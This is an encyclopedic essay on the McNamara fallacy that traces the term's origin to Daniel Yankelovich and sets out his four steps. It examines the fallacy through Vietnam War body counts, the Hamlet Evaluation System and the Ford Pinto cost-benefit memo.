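# The McNamara fallacy: pricing lives and deciding by what can be measured

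## What the McNamara fallacy is

The McNamara fallacy, also called the quantitative fallacy, is the mistake of basing decisions on what is easy to measure and treating anything without a number as unimportant or non-existent. It is named after Robert McNamara (1916–2009), an American executive who ran the Ford Motor Company and then was US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, through much of the Vietnam War. People most often accuse others of the fallacy when lives are at stake, as with generals who count enemy dead, carmakers who weigh deaths against the price of a part, and hospitals that manage by targets.

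### McNamara and the origin of the term

McNamara was an accountant by training, and at 24 he became the youngest professor at Harvard Business School. The American Interest's *The Costs of Accountability* (2015) places him in a tradition begun by Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who coined the term "scientific management". Taylor wanted to replace what workmen knew from practice with methods that managers planned and monitored. McNamara's generation did something similar with accounts. He was one of the "Whiz Kids", ten US Army Air Forces veterans who became executives at Ford in 1946, according to Welcome to the Jungle's *Ever heard of the "McNamara Fallacy"?* (2020). He was president of the company when John F. Kennedy's administration recruited him.

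The phrase came from Daniel Yankelovich, a social scientist and pollster who ran a market research firm. On 15 October 1971 he gave a speech, "The New Odds", to a marketing conference of the Sales Executives Club of New York. *Sales Management* magazine printed his argument that November as "Interpreting the New Life Styles". Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* reproduces the magazine's definition, in which someone facing a complex problem full of intangibles measures only the parts that are easy to quantify. He does this either because the other parts are hard to measure or because he assumes that they can't matter much or don't exist.

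Many later accounts give the date as 1972, including *The McNamara Fallacy* (2018), a post on the website MetaFilter. The error probably comes from people quoting the passage from *Corporate Priorities*, a business study published that year. The magazine's date rules out 1972 as the origin, and two other sources fit the earlier date. Zornow (1971), the president of Kodak, gave the speech *The Meaning of Marketing* to the same club on the same October day. *Role Conflict* (Nason and Armstrong, 1972) cites a *Wall Street Journal* item of 24 November 1971 for a Yankelovich speech to the club. It mentions only his finding that public confidence in business had collapsed, so it supports the date of the speech but not of the phrase. The correction is only a matter of months, but it changes the picture a little. Yankelovich was speaking to marketing people during the war, and he told them that business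 and government had rightly celebrated the strengths of McNamara's method.

The idea is slightly older than the name. In *Historians' Fallacies*, the historian David Hackett Fischer (1970) described a "quantitative fallacy" among his colleagues, which he defined as the idea that "the facts which count best count most". The wider public got the phrase "McNamara fallacy" from Charles Handy's management book *The Empty Raincoat*. Kelleher (2021), in *‘McNamara’s’ and Other Fallacies in Dentistry*, credits Handy with popularising it but dates the book to 1984, about ten years too early. Beddowes (1994), in *The dilemma of not being where we hoped*, reviewed the book for The Independent in February 1994.

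### The four steps

Yankelovich described the fallacy as a slide in four steps, and he attached a verdict to each.

People start by measuring whatever is easy to measure. Yankelovich thought this was fine as far as it goes, and it's hard to see where else anyone could start. The only danger at this stage is that people choose what to study by how easy it is to measure. *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine-learning systems in materials science* (2025) gives a recent example. Researchers score some models for discovering materials on how well they predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. The score is a good measure of prediction, but it doesn't show whether a model can find usable materials, because whether a laboratory could make a material depends on reaction pathways and the availability of ingredients.

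The next step is to disregard what can't be easily measured or give it an arbitrary value, which Yankelovich called artificial and misleading. This step combines two different mistakes, since omitting a good and inventing a figure for it can push a decision in opposite directions. The printed article has "can't be measured" where the usual version of the speech has "can't be easily measured". The difference matters because a bigger research budget may help when something is hard to measure, but not when it can't be measured at all.

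Leaving out a factor can also make the remaining numbers misleading. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (Charpentier, 2025) illustrates this with two fictional hospitals ranked on mortality. Suppose, using invented figures, that each hospital treats 1,000 patients. North takes 900 severe cases and 100 mild ones, and loses 5% of the severe and 1% of the mild, for a total of 46 deaths. South takes 100 severe cases and 900 mild ones, and loses 8% of the severe and 2% of the mild, for a total of 26 deaths. North is better at treating both kinds of patient, yet its overall death rate is 4.6% against South's 2.6%. Anyone who ranks the hospitals without recording severity will send patients to the worse one. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias.

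In the next step, people presume that what they can't easily measure isn't very important. Yankelovich called this blindness. People are drawing a conclusion about the world from the limits of their measuring tools, and nothing supports the inference. The difficulty of measuring grief, for example, is no evidence about how much grief matters. O'Mahony (2017), writing about hospital mortality data and targets in Britain's National Health Service, reduces the whole fallacy to this step: "if it cannot be measured, it is not important".

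In the last step, people conclude that what they can't easily measure doesn't exist. Yankelovich called this suicide. It is more serious than the step before, in which people only assume that such things are unimportant. A manager who thinks morale is a minor matter can still change her mind when evidence of bad morale comes in, but one who thinks it doesn't exist has no reason to collect the evidence. Hardly anyone says this out loud, and it is more likely to show up as a report that has no box for the missing item.

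Later definitions are often looser. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) applies the term to the belief that quantitative information is more valuable than other information, and warns developers of AI systems against ignoring the history behind discrimination because of that belief. The warning is reasonable, but the definition is too broad. It could include someone who has good reasons to prefer a careful count to an anecdote, but still believes that the count leaves out many important things.

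### Four operations that critics run together

Critics of deciding by numbers often have four separate operations in mind: measuring a good, leaving a good out, converting several goods to one unit, and adding benefits across people.

A hospital has to choose between two ward policies. Policy A frees 100 bed-days a month (a bed-day is one bed for one day). Policy B frees 80 but lets dying patients be with their families.

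Measuring here means counting bed-days. The hospital counts them because a sick person can use the bed, so the bed-day is a *proxy*, a measured quantity that stands in for something one cares about but does not measure directly. Proxies can be good or bad. A ward can free a bed-day by curing a patient sooner or by sending him home too early, and the count is the same. An objection to this step is about the particular measure chosen, and a better measure would answer it.

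If the hospital compares the policies on bed-days alone, it leaves out the families' presence, and A wins by 100 to 80. The hospital would have reached the same result by valuing the families' presence at zero bed-days, so the omission amounts to a rather extreme valuation.

Converting means giving the families' presence a value in the same unit as the rest, say *v* bed-days. Policy B is then worth 80 + *v*, which beats A only if *v* is more than 20. A manager who sets *v* at 15 picks A, while one who sets it at 25 picks B. If neither based the figure on anything they had observed, the choice rests on an arbitrary number. Cost-benefit analysis, which compares options by the sum of their benefits minus the sum of their costs, does the same conversion with money as the unit.

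Converting still has much in its favor. The arithmetic shows that the hospital only has to judge whether the families' presence is worth more than 20 bed-days, which nurses and patients can sensibly argue about without knowing *v* exactly. A manager who refuses to name a figure still has to choose, and if she chooses B, she has acted as though *v* were at least 20. On this view, her choice already depends on a judgment about *v*, and writing it down only opens that judgment to criticism.

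But the conversion can also bring in assumptions that nobody made. *Qualitative Decision Methods for Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (2015) points out that when a method scores options on several criteria and combines the scores with weights, the people affected are often unaware of its mathematical assumptions. Suppose the hospital rescales each criterion so that the worst policy on the list gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then weights the two criteria equally. Policy A scores 1 for bed-days and 0 for families, policy B scores 0 and 1, and they tie. Now somebody adds policy C, which frees no beds and admits no families. A still scores 1 and 0, but B's 80 bed-days are now four-fifths of the way from worst to best, so B scores 0.8 and 1. B now wins by 1.8 to 1, although nobody has learned anything new about A or B or changed their mind about what matters.

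A deeper objection is that there is no true value of *v* to find. Two goods are *incommensurable* if no common scale of value can measure them both. Two options are *incomparable* if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. Incomparability is the stronger claim. A doctor may believe that no exchange rate exists between bed-days and a family's last week together, and still be sure that policy B is better. *Citation Statistics* (2009), a critique of ranking researchers by how often others cite them, says that many things, real and abstract, have no simple order in which any two can be compared. In the ward, policy A does better on one good and policy B on the other, so the facts alone don't rank the policies. They may still be comparable, because a judgement about what matters more might rank them.

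The figure of 100 bed-days already involves *aggregation*, or adding across people. The total is the same whether 100 patients each get a bed one day earlier or one patient gets a bed for 100 days. Policy B's extra benefit goes to a few dying people and their relatives, while the 20 bed-days it gives up might have gone to many strangers. Someone can accept every measurement and a common unit, yet deny that small benefits to many people together outweigh a large loss to a few. Someone else may be willing to add up bed-days across patients but refuse to convert family time into bed-days. An argument that settles one of these disagreements may not settle the other.

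### Why it is a fallacy about numbers and not a case against them

The word "fallacy" comes from a Latin root for deceit, and as BMJ's *Medical fallacies* explains, it came to mean an instance of unsound reasoning. The McNamara fallacy is a fallacy in this later sense. The bed-day figures may be completely accurate, but it is unsound to conclude that something doesn't matter because we have no figure for it.

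Fischer thought every historian should count everything he can, by the best available method, and he had no patience with colleagues who treated counting as an enemy of the human spirit. But he objected to judging facts important because one can count them. He compared this habit to the old story of the drunkard who dropped his key elsewhere but looks for it under the street lamp because the light is better there.

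Fischer's example of the damage is Jackson Main's book on social class in revolutionary America. Main counted property, income, occupations and movement between classes, and concluded that class rested on property rather than inherited status. Fischer agreed that this was true to some degree, but property is easy to count and inherited status, which involves things like deference, is not, so the method had biased the answer. Warren Miller, a defender of quantitative research, had complained that traditional scholars also neglect questions their methods can't handle. Fischer replied that a fault in someone else's method doesn't make countability a test of importance. His reply is logically fair, though Miller's complaint still matters to anyone choosing between the two methods.

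Yankelovich did not oppose measurement either; he made his living from surveys. In a 2000 interview, he recalled Senator Moynihan's saying that what counts in American politics is what is measured. He also recalled the long-standing complaint that the country lacked social indicators to set beside its economic ones. These remarks suggest more measurement as the remedy.

The charge therefore holds only if the missing good matters enough to change the decision. If the families' presence is worth 5 bed-days, the hospital that ignored it still chose correctly, though by luck. The accusation is easy to make, and people have made it in odd places. The MetaFilter post lists uses in religion, medicine, education and advertising, and even in defence of the killings under Rodrigo Duterte, then president of the Philippines.

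### Three claims under one name

A person who invokes the McNamara fallacy may be making an empirical claim that decisions based on numbers turn out worse, a moral claim that nobody should put a price on lives, or a mathematical claim that maximising one measure damages the others. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, an economist who is comfortable pricing lives may still think that body counts were a terrible guide to the war in Vietnam. A philosopher who finds such prices repugnant may concede that an agency saves more people by using them.

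The mathematical claim is the one that theorems can settle, within their assumptions. It is closely related to *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure tends to lose its link to what it stood for once it becomes a target. For example, a teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more and starts to give marks for asking, and soon pupils ask pointless questions to get the marks. The McNamara fallacy doesn't require any such reaction. The hospital can pick the wrong policy using accurate figures that nobody is gaming, because it left something out. Theorems can establish when raising one quantity must lower another, and audits of automated systems, which choose by a fixed numerical objective, can show whether those conditions hold in practice.

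The moral claim has to be judged mostly by philosophical argument. Valuation studies can estimate the value of a statistical life, which is the money a group would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death, but they don't establish whether a government may base its decisions on that estimate. Experiments with people and tests of language models can show which trade-offs people and machines make, but not whether those trade-offs are right.

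The evidence for the empirical claim consists of case histories, the record of regulators, experiments on how people choose, and audits. All of it faces the same difficulty, because calling a result worse requires something to compare it with. If a war went badly under a system of statistics, we know that the statistics failed to prevent the disaster, but to show that they caused it, we also need some idea of what commanders would have done without them.

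## Case history: body counts and hamlet scores in Vietnam

In Vietnam, American forces fought the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas of South Vietnam, as well as regular troops from North Vietnam. There was no fixed front line, so commanders could not judge whether they were winning by the ground they gained or lost. They used other measures instead, and the most notorious was the number of enemy dead.

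### Attrition and the crossover point

The body count made sense under a theory of attrition. An army that loses people faster than it can replace them must eventually run out, so a side with far more firepower can hope to win by wearing the other down. The goal was the "crossover point", which *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) defines as the point where Viet Cong deaths and defections exceed new recruits. A reviewer in Small Wars Journal lists it among McNamara's own measures of success, and it shaped the strategy of General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam until 1968.

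If the enemy recruited 5,000 people a month and lost 6,000, to use invented figures, its army would shrink by 1,000 a month. Anyone who accepts the theory has a good reason to count the dead, because deaths make up a large part of the losses. So counting bodies wasn't in itself a case of the McNamara fallacy.

The planners wrongly assumed that American forces controlled enemy losses. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, argues that the US military vastly underestimated how many casualties the enemy would accept and how far it could limit them by refusing to fight. An army that can choose its battles can keep its losses below its recruitment for a very long time.

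They also treated recruitment as independent of the killing. Suppose that every two deaths bring in one extra recruit, perhaps a brother who joins up in anger. The 6,000 deaths then produce 3,000 recruits on top of the usual 5,000, and the enemy grows by 2,000 a month. The Americans would have to kill more than 10,000 a month to shrink the enemy force. If every death brings in a recruit, no number of deaths would shrink it. Commanders couldn't tell from the body count, however accurate, which of these situations they were in.

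### How the army counted the dead

Small infantry patrols counted the bodies they found, often haphazardly, and reported the total to their superiors. The largest share of the count came from artillery fire and bombing, and according to Askonas, those assessments were more controlled and conservative.

The army judged officers by the body counts they themselves reported. These officers usually held a field command for six or twelve months. Building roads and winning support for the government took longer, but an officer could raise his body count within his tour by pursuing the enemy more aggressively. Douglas Kinnard, an army general who later became a political scientist, once overheard a colonel tell a senior general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. "Well, brigade commanders aren't," the general replied, according to the obituary *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general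 and professor, dies at 91* (2013).

Some officers double-counted the dead or sent troops on unnecessary missions, and others counted any dead Vietnamese as an enemy soldier. Nelson, writing about the army's own war-crimes files, lists the body count among the policies that led to atrocities, because commanders used it to measure results and hand out rewards. In 1970 the army's general counsel examined whether the pressure for high body counts led troops to break the rules on when they could fire, and saw "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation. Dell and Querubin, who cite his report, add that Acemoglu and colleagues later found that similar incentives led to civilian deaths in Colombia.

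An honest count would correct the record when an officer invents ten dead, but it would not stop his men from shooting ten farmers, because he may already be reporting the number of bodies accurately.

### Operation Speedy Express

From December 1968 to the end of May 1969, the US Army's 9th Infantry Division, under Major General Julian Ewell, tried to bring the northern Mekong Delta under government control. The division claimed 10,899 enemy dead for the loss of 267 Americans, according to *A My Lai a Month*, an article named after the 1968 massacre of Vietnamese villagers by American soldiers. The division captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 dead, although the guerrillas were well armed.

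The ratio doesn't prove that most of the dead were civilians, because helicopters and artillery kill from a distance and survivors may carry off the rifles. A senior officer in the division said that helicopter crews often caught unarmed enemy in open fields, but Vietnamese villagers told a reporter that those people were farmers working in their rice fields. In 1972 the army's Inspector General estimated that there were 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. If all of those people died and the division reported every one of them as an enemy, civilians made up 46% to 64% of the count. Neither condition is certain, but even half that share would be 23% to 32%.

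Ewell's superiors could have questioned his figures at the time by comparing reported guerrilla losses with captured weapons, which needed no new data. *The War in Numbers*, a chapter on the war's statistics, explains that in the early 1960s the figures for captured weapons were much more reliable than those for guerrilla losses. Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins* notes that journalists and others later made this comparison. Ewell got a promotion and a higher command, although, according to Askonas, officials in charge of pacification, the effort to secure the countryside and win over its people, were furious that the operation had undone years of their work.

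### What the generals thought

In 1974 Kinnard sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, and promised them anonymity. About 111 of them (64%) replied, according to Frank Jones in War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College. Of these, 61% said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55% called the kill ratio, which compares enemy deaths with one's own, a misleading way to estimate progress. One general called the scale of the false reporting a blot on the army's honor. Jones takes the phrase "often inflated" from Kinnard's book, but Kinnard's obituary reports the 61% as saying "grossly exaggerated", based on remarks he made to The Washington Post.

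The generals had little to gain from admitting this, since the false reports came from units under their command. But they answered after US combat troops had left, when it was easier to find fault, and more than a third of those surveyed did not reply. They agreed less about tactics than about the body count. According to HistoryNet, 38% thought "search and destroy", the practice of hunting down enemy units, was sound, 26% thought it was sound at first but not later, and 32% thought it was not sound.

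Askonas disputes that the totals were wildly wrong. Based on what historians now know about North Vietnamese casualties, he thinks headquarters was off by no more than 15 or 20%. He and the generals could both be right. Units may have reported dead civilians as enemies while missing dead soldiers whom their comrades had carried away. These errors would partly cancel in the national total, but even if that total was roughly correct, a general could not use it to find out which of his colonels was lying.

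### The Hamlet Evaluation System

Headquarters took in more than 180 metrics by Askonas's count, so the popular picture of commanders watching a single number is wrong, at least there. One of the most ambitious was the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the United States and South Vietnam started in 1967 to track who controlled the countryside. A hamlet is a small settlement, and several make up a village.

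At first, American advisers in each district used their own judgement to grade hamlets from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Two studies in 1968 found that the grades didn't always match conditions in the hamlets, so the US government hired a defence consulting firm to design a more objective system. According to Dell and Querubin, from July 1969 the advisers and their subordinates answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy, some monthly and some quarterly. They worked with South Vietnamese district and province heads, who visited hamlets and interviewed residents. The advisers' teams collected no data on hamlets under Viet Cong control, which accounted for about 3% of the monthly observations.

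A computer then turned the answers into one letter. The designers had sorted most of the questions into 19 groups, called submodels. For each submodel, the computer started by giving a hamlet a 20% chance of belonging to each of the five classes. It revised those chances after every answer using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of A hamlets go a month without an attack, as do 80% of Bs, 60% of Cs, 40% of Ds and 30% of Es. If a hamlet had no attack that month, its chance of being an A rises from 20% to 90/300, or 30%. The chances for B to E become about 27%, 20%, 13% and 10%. An A is worth 5 points, a B 4, and so on down to 1 for an E, so the hamlet's expected score is 3.53. The computer rounds this to 4, a B.

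It then combined the 19 rounded scores two or three at a time until only one remained. When it combined two, it took their average and rounded down. The rounding could rank hamlets in the wrong order. For example, if hamlet X scored 5.0 and 4.49 on two submodels, these became 5 and 4, and X got a B. If hamlet Y scored 4.5 on both, these became 5 and 5, and Y got an A, although X had the higher average before rounding.

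The system was also less objective than it looked. The designers got the probabilities by surveying field officers, whom they told they would be helping to design "a Bayesian processor". The officers' answers varied widely, so the designers threw out the extreme ones and averaged the rest. The resulting probabilities resemble the arbitrary values in Yankelovich's second step, although the officers did have experience of the countryside.

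Even so, Dell and Querubin found that large changes in a hamlet's score went with real changes in its security. David Donovan, who watched advisers collect the data during his tour of duty, complained in a 1985 memoir that they were hasty and inflated their answers over time to feign progress. The haste is plausible, but scores tended to fall during the years that Dell and Querubin studied, which is hard to explain if most advisers were steadily inflating them.

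### Lansdale's x-factor

According to a much-repeated story, McNamara was drawing up a list of things to measure early in 1962 when Edward Lansdale, an air force general and specialist in guerrilla war, told him to add an "x-factor". McNamara wrote it down in pencil and asked what it was. Lansdale said it was the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara erased it and said sarcastically that he couldn't measure it.

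The source is the preface to Rufus Phillips's 2008 memoir, *Why Vietnam Matters*. *'Tangibles' vs. 'Intangibles' in Vietnam*, an excerpt from the book, describes another briefing, at which Lansdale covered McNamara's desk with handmade pistols and bamboo stakes to show that a badly equipped enemy was winning through ideas. McNamara let him talk for about ten minutes and asked if that was all. Phillips shared Lansdale's view of the war and published these recollections more than four decades after the events supposedly happened, so the dialogue in particular deserves some caution.

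McNamara's successors tried to measure the x-factor, public feeling, and found it hard but not impossible. From March 1970, two years after he left office, Vietnamese interviewers visited six randomly chosen hamlets in each province every month. They asked 15 randomly chosen people in each hamlet about local officials, the national government and the war.

### The case for the analysts

Alain Enthoven ran the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office under McNamara, and K. Wayne Smith worked with him there. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), they argued that the war had suffered from too little analysis and that critics were wrong to blame their office. The office did not run the war, they wrote, and its own studies had cast doubt on attrition because the enemy started most of the fighting and so could control its losses.

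Enthoven and Smith were defending their own work, but Askonas reaches the same conclusion about the enemy's control over its own losses. He takes most of his details from the military historian Gregory Daddis's book *No Sure Victory* (2011). The office also studied awkward subjects. Its declassified studies, which Dell and Querubin cite, showed that more than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not made in response to real-time intelligence.

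The defence is weaker for McNamara himself. *The War in Numbers* names him and General Paul Harkins, the first head of the US command in Vietnam, as the officials who most conspicuously pressed for statistics that showed progress in the early 1960s. A secretary of defense who wants good news from his figures makes them less reliable, however careful his analysts are.

If Enthoven and Smith are right, some of the best arguments against attrition came from quantitative analysts, and the people in charge pursued it anyway. The usual moral of the story, that the military chose attrition because the numbers favored it and only people with long experience could see the problem, then needs some revision.

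Daddis instead blames officials who relied on summary statistics without asking carefully what they implied about whether a policy was working. He thinks the people who collected the data worked hard enough. Askonas calls the body count an example of Goodhart's law, which fits the colonels' behavior well. He thinks the count would have remained valuable if headquarters had somehow collected it in secret, which suggests that much of the damage came from tying careers to it.

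### What the bombing did to the hamlets

The economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin found a way to test one of these policies. Air force planners considered a hamlet's overall grade, among other things, when they allocated bombing missions each week, but they never saw the unrounded scores behind it. A hamlet just below a cutoff therefore looked worse to them than one just above it, even though conditions in the two were almost the same. Which side a hamlet fell on was more or less a matter of luck, so the economists could compare what happened to the two groups.

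To do this, they had to rebuild the unrounded scores. The answers to the questions had survived on computer tapes because lawyers subpoenaed them in a lawsuit involving IBM, and the probability tables turned up in uncatalogued documents at Fort McNair. Their main sample has about 12,200 hamlets, each counted once, when its score first came near a cutoff. Scoring just below a cutoff raised the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas by 5.4 percentage points in the next quarter. The average share was 28%.

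They also checked whether something other than the strikes could explain the differences. Hamlets on either side of the cutoffs had looked alike beforehand. In 1969, when the computer calculated grades but nobody sent them to the planners, the cutoffs made no difference to later bombing. The grades didn't seem to affect where ground troops or development teams went.

Bombing helped the Viet Cong. Going from no bombing to the average amount raised the probability that a village had an active guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, compared with a sample average of 38%. The squads were made up of local people, so the increase can't simply come from fighters moving in from elsewhere. Bombing also lowered the probability that the local government collected taxes by 25 points and access to primary school by 16 points.

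The estimates are imprecise. For the guerrilla squads, the published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 49 points. The estimated rise in Viet Cong attacks on officials, local security forces and civilians is 9 points, but its interval just includes zero. The results also apply only to hamlets that planners bombed because of a slightly lower grade. Planners would have bombed an important target regardless of its grade if they had detailed intelligence on it, and those strikes may have worked better.

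Even so, this counts against the crossover theory. Dell and Querubin think that bombs often hit civilians and that the resulting grievances won the insurgents more support, so bombing probably did create angry recruits like those in the earlier example. Nobody can say how many recruits there were for each enemy death, because the death figures are too unreliable.

Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade. The lower grade made more bombing likely, because a planner who looked only at the grades would see a hamlet in trouble and send more aircraft.

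*Nation building through foreign intervention*, Dell and Querubin's summary of their research, explains that the military didn't save the unrounded scores because its computers couldn't handle them. Keeping them would have shown planners that a hamlet at 4.49 was hardly different from one at 4.51. But planners would still have bombed the less secure hamlets, since even a perfect measure of security doesn't show whether bombing improves security.

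The neglected answers on the tapes were more useful than the lost decimals. Somebody could have used them to compare bombed hamlets with similar ones that escaped bombing, a comparison that rounding had made possible by giving similar hamlets different scores. Robert Komer, who directed the agency behind the system, wrote in 1970 that its "full exploitation may have to be left to the academic community", and academics took more than 40 years to do it.

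### What one war can show

Vietnam is a detailed example of how measures fail. A colonel needed bodies for his next promotion, and a hamlet could lose a grade over a hundredth of a point. It is harder to show that the measures caused the American defeat. The army had preferred heavy firepower since the Civil War, long before McNamara, and it counted enemy dead, ammunition fired and days of large-scale operations. The Marines preferred to put small units into villages, and they measured their work by development and local security. Each service chose measures that suited the war it already wanted to fight, so the army might have fought in much the same way if McNamara had banned the body count.

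Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between a Marine region and an Army region. The Viet Cong attacked less on the Marine side, and people there had a better opinion of the United States and the South Vietnamese government. But the two services differed in strategy as well as measures, and perhaps in other ways, so we can't attribute these results to the measures alone. The comparison also doesn't show that the Marines' approach would have won the war, or even that it was better than staying out.

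We also can't learn from a single war how often measures fail. People study the body count because the United States lost, and far fewer historians would study a count that helped a general win. A long list of famous failures has the same problem. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to choose their cases before they knew how the decisions turned out.

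## Case history: the Ford Pinto memo

The other standard example of the McNamara fallacy comes from Ford, the company McNamara ran before he went to the Pentagon. From 1970 Ford sold the Pinto, a small, cheap car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In 1973 Ford wrote a memo that priced burn deaths at $200,000 each, but it concerned a different kind of crash and came too late to affect the Pinto's design. Most retellings wrongly say that Ford calculated in this memo that paying burn victims would be cheaper than fixing the Pinto, and so decided not to fix it.

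### The arithmetic

The magazine Mother Jones reprinted the memo's table as *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage Associated with the Static Rollover*. Ford's analysts estimated that a proposed federal rule on fuel leaks would prevent 180 burn deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 burned vehicles a year. They valued the prevented deaths at $200,000 each ($36 million), the injuries at $67,000 each ($12.1 million) and the vehicles at $700 each ($1.5 million), for a total benefit of about $49.5 million.

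The analysts put the cost of compliance at $11 a vehicle. For 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, the total was $137.5 million, nearly three times the benefit. The rule would have broken even if compliance had cost just under $4 a vehicle, or if each death had been priced at about $689,000.

### Where the $200,000 came from

Ford took its price from the government. In 1972 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency for car safety, put the cost of a road death at $200,725. A business school handout, AGSM's *The Pinto Case*, lists the components. Lost productivity makes up $173,000 of the total, or 86%. The rest includes $4,700 for insurance administration, $900 for the funeral and $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering. (The items as printed add up to $300 less than the total, so one of them is probably a misprint.)

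Almost all of this is what other people lose when someone dies. For a retired person who produced nothing, the list would have come to only $27,725. The agency could look up wages and hospital bills, but it had no comparable record of how much people want to stay alive. Its $10,000 for pain and suffering looks like the kind of arbitrary value Yankelovich warned about in his second step.

### How it became the Pinto memo

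Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) made the memo famous. The article claimed that Pinto fires had killed at least 500 people, and perhaps as many as 900, who would otherwise have escaped serious injury. It said Ford had delayed improvements for eight years because its cost-benefit analysis showed they weren't profitable. It also blamed McNamara for bringing this way of thinking into government, although he had left Ford about seven years before work on the Pinto began.

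Mother Jones reported that Ford's director of automotive safety had sent the memo to the Department of Transportation. But the magazine treated rollovers and rear-end collisions as one problem, which made the memo's $11 figure look like the cost of fixing the Pinto.

Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, corrected the story in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). WardsAuto, a trade publication, had repeated the old version until a Ford manager complained. According to its summary of Schwartz's findings, the memo concerned fires after rollovers in American cars in general, Ford wrote it for regulators, and its analysts did not estimate what the company would pay in lawsuits. Overlawyered, a blog critical of litigation, gives a similar summary.

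Neither outlet is neutral, but readers can check most of this against the table. Its heading refers to the "static rollover test". Its 12.5 million vehicles can't all be Pintos, since Ford was making about half a million of those a year. The $200,000 price dates from 1972, after the Pinto went into production in August 1970.

People still repeat the old version. In 2008, a newspaper blog in The Spokesman-Review relabelled the memo's prices as out-of-court settlements and put the cost of recalling the Pinto at $121 million. That is $11 for each of 11 million cars, more than three times the number of Pintos Ford built. Leigey and Stelzmiller (2022), in a reference article on the court case, say that Ford found lawsuits cheaper than a repair.

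### What the Grimshaw jury saw

In May 1972 a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a Ford Galaxie hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles an hour. The Pinto caught fire. Lilly Gray, the driver, died of her burns a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with permanent disfigurement. He and Gray's family sued Ford.

The evidence against Ford was strong without the memo, which doesn't appear in the statement of facts in the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981). Ford's prototypes had leaked fuel when a barrier struck them from behind at 21 miles an hour. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that top management knew about the danger and approved the car anyway to save money.

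The jurors also saw an internal report from April 1971 that recommended waiting from 1974 until 1976 to fit a protective "flak suit" or bladder to the fuel tanks of all Ford cars. Either device would have cost $4 to $8 a car, and the delay would save Ford $20.9 million.

The court listed the price of several design changes. A stronger rear structure would have cost $4.20, an axle housing without exposed bolts $2.10, a better bumper $2.60 and eight more inches of crush space $6.40, for a total of $15.30 a car. These changes would have made the tank safe in a rear-end collision with a car the size of the Galaxie at 34 to 38 miles an hour, so they might well have saved Gray's life.

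The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge denied Ford a new trial on the condition that Grimshaw accept only $3.5 million in punitive damages. The appeal court upheld the judgment.

The appeal judges had to read the evidence in the way most favorable to the plaintiffs, who had won at trial, so their account presents the plaintiffs' case at its strongest. That account also isn't independent of the one in Mother Jones. Copp told Schwartz that he had been a major source for the magazine's article, according to *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a paper on blame and legal liability in the case.

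### Which criticisms survive

The magazine's death toll is probably too high. According to AGSM, fewer than 30 people died in Pinto accidents. That figure must cover only deaths from fires, since crashes of all kinds killed roughly 300 people a year for every million Pintos on the road.

The Pinto's overall safety record was also fairly ordinary for a small car. *Polishing up the Pinto* reports Schwartz's figures of 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos each year, against 7.3 for small cars generally and 6.8 for all vehicles. In 1975 the Pinto's total death rate was 8.7% below the average for subcompacts.

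These averages hide the defect people complained about, because most fatal crashes aren't rear-end collisions. In rear-end crashes with fire, the Pinto's death rate was about 22% higher than that of comparable cars. Schwartz warned against relying on this figure. The comparison group included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank in the back, and the sample included later Pintos that Ford had already improved. The Pinto wasn't the only small car with a weak tank. In 1973, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety drove cars into the backs of parked ones at just under 40 miles an hour, and both the Pinto and its rival, the Chevrolet Vega, leaked fuel.

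Still, Schwartz's correction doesn't clear Ford. If the Grimshaw evidence is right, Ford's executives knew from the company's own tests that the tank was vulnerable at low speeds, and they put off cheap repairs to save money. In 1978 the safety agency moved to declare the fuel system defective, and Ford recalled the cars and fitted a plastic shield in front of the tank. Between the recall notice and the arrival of the parts, six people died in Pinto fires after rear impacts, according to the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group. Prosecutors in Indiana brought criminal charges against Ford over the deaths of three young women in a Pinto fire, but a jury acquitted the company in March 1980.

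The way Ford designed the Pinto looks more like the McNamara fallacy than the memo does. Lee Iacocca, the executive behind the car, wanted it to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. According to Mother Jones, Ford rejected a plastic part that stopped the bolts from piercing the tank because it added a pound and a dollar. The magazine relied on an anonymous engineer for its account of how strictly Iacocca enforced the limits, so that account deserves some caution. But the published list of objectives for the Pinto included weight, price, fuel consumption and even appearance, and it left out safety. An engineer who wanted to spend another dollar on the tank would have been working against the price target, with no safety objective to cite in support.

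### General Motors and the Ivey memo

In June 1973 Edward Ivey, a young engineer at General Motors (GM), also put a price on deaths by fire. Jalopnik's *The Ivey Memo* reproduces most of what he wrote. He assumed that accidents with fuel-fed fires killed at most 500 people a year in GM cars, and valued each death at $200,000, a figure he took from a government study. He divided the total, $100 million a year, by the 41 million GM cars on the road and got about $2.40 a car.

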